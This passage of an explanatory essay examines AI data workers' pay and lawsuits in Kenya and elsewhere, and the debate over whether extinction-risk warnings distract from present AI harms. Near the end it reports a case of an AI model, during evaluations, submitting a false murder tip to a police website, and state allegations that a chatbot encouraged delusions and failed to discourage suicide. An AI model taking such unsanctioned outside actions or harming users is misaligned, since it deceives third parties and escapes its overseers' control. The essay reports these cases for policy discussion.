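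Between 2023 and 2025, 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, took part in the project. Each worker or small group chose a question, learned research methods and interviewed colleagues. It paid them €35 an hour, the wage of a junior researcher in Germany, usually for 50 to 70 hours. Lawyers checked the results before publication because many workers had signed confidentiality agreements. The 21 finished works include reports, comics, podcasts and films.

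Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama, interviewed other migrant women there. She documented gender-based violence and found that women who depended on work visas were especially vulnerable. She also learned of migrants stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs, and the project helped set up a fund that got 11 women home. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works for several platforms from Colombia, made an animated film about workers like her. She found that they have almost no formal protection and rely on each other's Facebook and WhatsApp groups to get by. In Germany, three moderators of Meta's platforms recorded a podcast with their voices distorted, in which they complained that their own trade union had given them no legal protection.

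These accounts are good evidence that such things happen but poor evidence of how often. The organisers recruited only workers who were already active in a union, works council or similar group. This probably excluded contented workers, which would make conditions look worse than they are, and the most isolated and frightened workers, which would make them look better. The organisers also have a political aim, and Gebru is one of the paper's co-authors. To their credit, Miceli and colleagues report that they were unsure what to do when one participant favoured neoliberal economic policies.

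### Courts, unions and standards

Kenyan judges have had to decide whether a company can avoid responsibility for workers by hiring them through a contractor. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, has summarised the cases. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over alleged human trafficking, poor mental health support and union-busting. In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them.

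Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court rejected both points, and in the second case a judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators used its software. In June 2023 the court ordered interim medical and psychological care. Mc Laughlin (2023) explains in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* that the court also told the government to review how the law protects digital workers. Mediation failed later that year. Meta lost an appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

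In April 2026, after another postponement in February, the labour court ruled for 187 former moderators in a case against Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Meta has fought earlier rulings, so this one may not end the case.

The victories have not made the jobs safer. Mbioh (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Kent, points out that moderators lost employment, residency and psychiatric care even as the courts recognised their trauma. In the same month as the ruling, Meta ended another contract with Sama, putting about 1,100 jobs at risk, according to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026). Many of these workers trained AI. They had six days' notice, according to the Oversight Lab, an advocacy group cited in *Kenyan outsourcing company for Meta sacks workers* (2026). Some had reportedly had to watch footage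 from Meta's smart glasses in which the wearers used the toilet or had sex.

Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a new suit for about $28 million that covers work on the glasses. The insecurity extends beyond Kenya. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Spanish union has sued Meta and the contractor Telus over 2,062 redundancies in Barcelona, although the larger unions had agreed to the terms.

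Workers have begun to organise. In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed Africa's first content moderators' union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Kenyan labellers started the Data Labelers Association in 2025. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* reports that a Kenyan court has also held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling could matter more than any single payout, because it gives workers a way to bargain before they are harmed.

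International rules have moved more slowly. In June 2025 the members of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, agreed to aim for a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and rules written for platforms may do little for workers employed by outsourcing firms.

### Is the pay better than the alternatives?

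Defenders of this work usually argue that a wage that looks terrible in San Francisco can be decent in Nairobi. Sama, which markets itself as an ethical company, claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Some workers would partly agree. One recalled telling managers, who said they were dropping OpenAI to protect staff from harmful content, that the job was "a way to provide for our families". Most of the team moved to other work that didn't pay the monthly $70 bonus for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs.

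The wage figures only modestly support this defence. The junior labellers, who made up most of the team, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. This comparison slightly understates Sama's pay, because its figures are after tax and minimum wages are normally set before tax. Even so, the figures hardly suggest that Sama paid generously. Alternatives also vary from worker to worker. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who had taught science to university students in his home country.

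Business Today reported that moderators have also complained in court that they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues abroad earned $18 to $20 for similar work. Living costs explain some of the difference, so the receptionist's pay is the better comparison.

The defence is weaker on security, because a job that beats the alternatives may disappear with six days' notice, and a migrant can lose the right to stay as a result. It is weakest on mental health, because people can compare wages before taking a job but can't easily predict what months of moderating disturbing material will do to them. Lawyers for the moderators alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 workers. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. These numbers come from one side of a lawsuit, have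 no comparison group, and concern people who moderated Facebook, so they don't establish a rate for data workers in general.

Some data work pays well. As models improved, companies needed people who could judge answers in medicine, law or advanced mathematics, and by 2025 recruiters such as Mercor were offering some of them more than $100 an hour. The Noema essay's phrase "army of underpaid" workers doesn't describe these experts, though many of them are also contractors without job security. Pay seems to depend on how hard a worker is to replace, since reading descriptions of child abuse pays less than checking a proof, even though it is no less necessary and far more unpleasant.

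The harms at Sama would be the same whether AI turned out to be overhyped or dangerous, so they aren't evidence for either view. People who fear AI may have an extra reason to care about these harms, since the detector the Kenyan workers helped build was a safety measure.

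## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Gebru complains that although a person can worry about Kenyan labellers and runaway machines at the same time, institutions don't, and talk of extinction gets the attention. She barely made this argument in January 2023, but she made it forcefully after a letter about the dangers of future AI cited her paper that March. Marx still makes it too. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, Marx blamed a mix of science fiction and delusion for distracting people from real harms.

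### The quarrel of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", and Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said the harms came from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

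Mitchell also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, who include the Musk Foundation, a major donor. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to warn about AI. Asked on CNN about Gebru, he said concerns like hers "aren't as existentially serious" as the possibility of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called his remark stunning. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she described him as a rich man unaffected by the present harms and said she heard his remark as "Those aren't existential to me".

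The two were using the word "existential" differently. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after face-recognition software misidentified her, and held her for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant. This seriously threatened her, but not the survival of humanity, which was Hinton's subject. His ranking of the two dangers is correct if a takeover is at all likely. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he kept to that ranking but said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

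Some of the anger was about Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was upset with Hinton for not speaking out there, especially after Gebru lost her job. Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he had stayed silent because colleagues he trusted gave conflicting accounts of her departure. Mitchell's grievance is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms.

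### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the complaint into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They name Gebru among its proponents, along with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. They drew the argument from press articles and don't claim that any one person accepts every step. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the paper's conclusion.

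The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects.

| Alleged effect | Objection from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply, and extra money could also pay for work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives already had the power to dominate; many academics and others give the same warnings, which strengthen the case for regulation |
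| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Companies also respond to present scandals, and frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing today. Swoboda and colleagues reply that alarm about one danger can make people notice others, so attention is not always zero-sum. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might tell companies to clean up their training data, which could do nothing to prevent extinction.

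Their first objection is convincing, because investors had an obvious reason to put money into AI once they had seen ChatGPT. The third is weaker. Their example is that Google's chief executive called the company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable". He was responding to a public embarrassment, so his remark doesn't show which subjects companies raise with legislators.

The fourth objection is now out of date. California and New York have since passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and Illinois has followed. According to Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety practices, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could soon die. Politicians do now legislate about severe risks, but it is still unclear whether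 present harms have received less attention as a result.

Clegg's name on the list is awkward for the critics because, as a Meta executive, he had business reasons to prefer that governments not worry about future models. The distraction argument can therefore be as useful to a company as the extinction warning.

### Why not deal with both?

Safety advocates usually reply that taking the doomsday risks seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), two doctoral researchers in AI safety, argued this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* and added that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Yoshua Bengio (2024) also rejects the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He had already listed discrimination and the concentration of power among AI's harms in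 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

Some of Gebru's allies hold the same view. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, signed the same statement on AI harms as Gebru. According to VentureBeat, Nelson then cited a working group's position that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

The two kinds of risk can also be connected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI could make a global catastrophe more likely without anyone building AGI. If automated systems spread false information or upset the balance of power between states, governments will find it harder to cooperate in a pandemic or contain a nuclear crisis. Blake Richards and three other researchers, who are sceptical of superintelligence, came close to this position in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.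 They thought a flawed, not very intelligent system connected to nuclear weapons was more likely to kill millions than a superintelligent one.

Some work helps with both present harms and extinction risks, but some helps with only one. Higher wages for labellers in Nairobi would do little to prevent a nuclear war, and testing whether a chatbot can help make a biological weapon would have done nothing for Woodruff.

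Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that even a small chance of extinction demands attention because so many lives are at stake. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. This reply works even if talk of extinction does distract from present harms, because the danger might justify some distraction. Gebru thinks the risk is overblown, so the argument won't persuade her.

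Critics answer that institutions can't do everything. A commentator in The Wire Science accepted that in theory we can attend to both extinction and present harms, but added that in practice "money and attention are finite". Richards and his co-authors pointed out that people also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention tends to concentrate on one subject. Both points are true, but they don't show which subjects lose attention when extinction gains it. It might be algorithmic bias, or subjects that have nothing to do with AI.

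### Testing attention

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

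Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

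The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The evidence for a rise was weaker on a ten-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, was 0.051, so a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if the headlines had no effect. That is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049.

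The better reason to discount the drop is that the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which rules out another drop of 0.42 among the Americans in the sample. The third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect found only among them.

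So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. But the distraction argument is mostly about legislators, editors and donors. A survey participant can rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of an editor running a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests, because the control group read no headlines. And opinions formed minutes after reading five headlines may differ from those formed over three years of news.

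Evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a check that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety side, but he looked for data when most people on both sides were making claims without it. He found that Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the warnings of that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

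Some evidence suggested that talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That may be so, but it did little to satisfy people who had hoped to discuss those harms at the summit. Biden's order no longer protects anyone, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but it is still evidence of what concerned governments in 2023.

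### Testing money

Grunewald also looked at grants, including those to Gebru's institute, DAIR. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.00 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.10 million over two years in August 2023, five months after the pause letter. Its annual support rose 65%, from about $333,000 to $550,000. The foundation's annual support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League grew faster, from $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

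These figures make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 immediately deprived critics like Gebru of funding. But DAIR's own funding may still have fallen. The MacArthur Foundation gave it $1.00 million over two years in 2021, and Grunewald's list shows no renewal. If nobody replaced that grant, DAIR lost $500,000 a year from MacArthur and gained $217,000 from Ford.

Foundations also plan their grants months ahead, so a check made in 2023 would miss a slow shift in their priorities. And it cannot show how much money the critics would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT made donors more interested in every aspect of AI, so work on present harms could have gained money but still received less than it otherwise would have. Grunewald called each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

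### Testing the law

Gebru warned that general-purpose models would escape the European Union's AI Act. The worry was sensible, because the first draft regulated systems by their intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The final Act of 2024 does cover general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary is less detailed than the list of ingredients Gebru had asked for in the interview. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

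These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Act deals with present harms too. Since February 2025 it has prohibited companies from indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, for some uses until December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, which has nothing to do with extinction, although the delay looks like the outcome Gebru feared, in which present harms have to wait.

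Gebru's newer charge is regulatory capture. Her complaint to Goodman about "self-policing" applies to the voluntary White House standards. It also partly applies to Google's proposal, discussed in a podcast by Frazier and Walker (2026), for an industry-based body under a federal agency to oversee the most advanced AI. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, thinks companies can no longer oppose all regulation because the public is afraid, so each is trying to put itself "in the driver's seat".

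The charge fits Dario Amodei's next proposals less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted governments to be able to block risky training, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Whatever his motives, he was asking for more than self-policing. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture".

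Gebru and Sacks make nearly opposite complaints. She fears rules so weak that companies can evade responsibility, while the usual fear behind Sacks's version is of rules so burdensome that only the biggest companies can afford to comply. Either can happen, so we can't judge a proposal by the phrase alone. A better test is how much the rules would cost the companies that support them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, whose fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. Those sums are trivial for companies of their size, which supports Gebru's suspicion. A government's power to stop a training run would cost them far more. But even Amodei's plan is aimed at severe risks, and it would have changed nothing for the labellers at Sama.

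Gebru also fears that talk of superintelligence helps companies escape liability, but their opponents can quote that talk against them. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's ordinary law against unfair business practices and cite the executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit may well fail, but it gives some reason to doubt that the warnings are a marketing strategy.

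The warnings have not stopped officials from suing over present harms either. In October, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states are trying to hold a company liable for its product, as Gebru asks.

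One small case is relevant to both sides of the debate. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This was a present harm, though a minor one, since the tip was marked as spam. It was also an action Anthropic had not intended, and safety advocates worry about such actions in more powerful systems. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other incidents, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

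Gebru might object to the phrase "unintended model actions" because it makes the model sound responsible. The police still blamed Anthropic. They called the two months the company took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).
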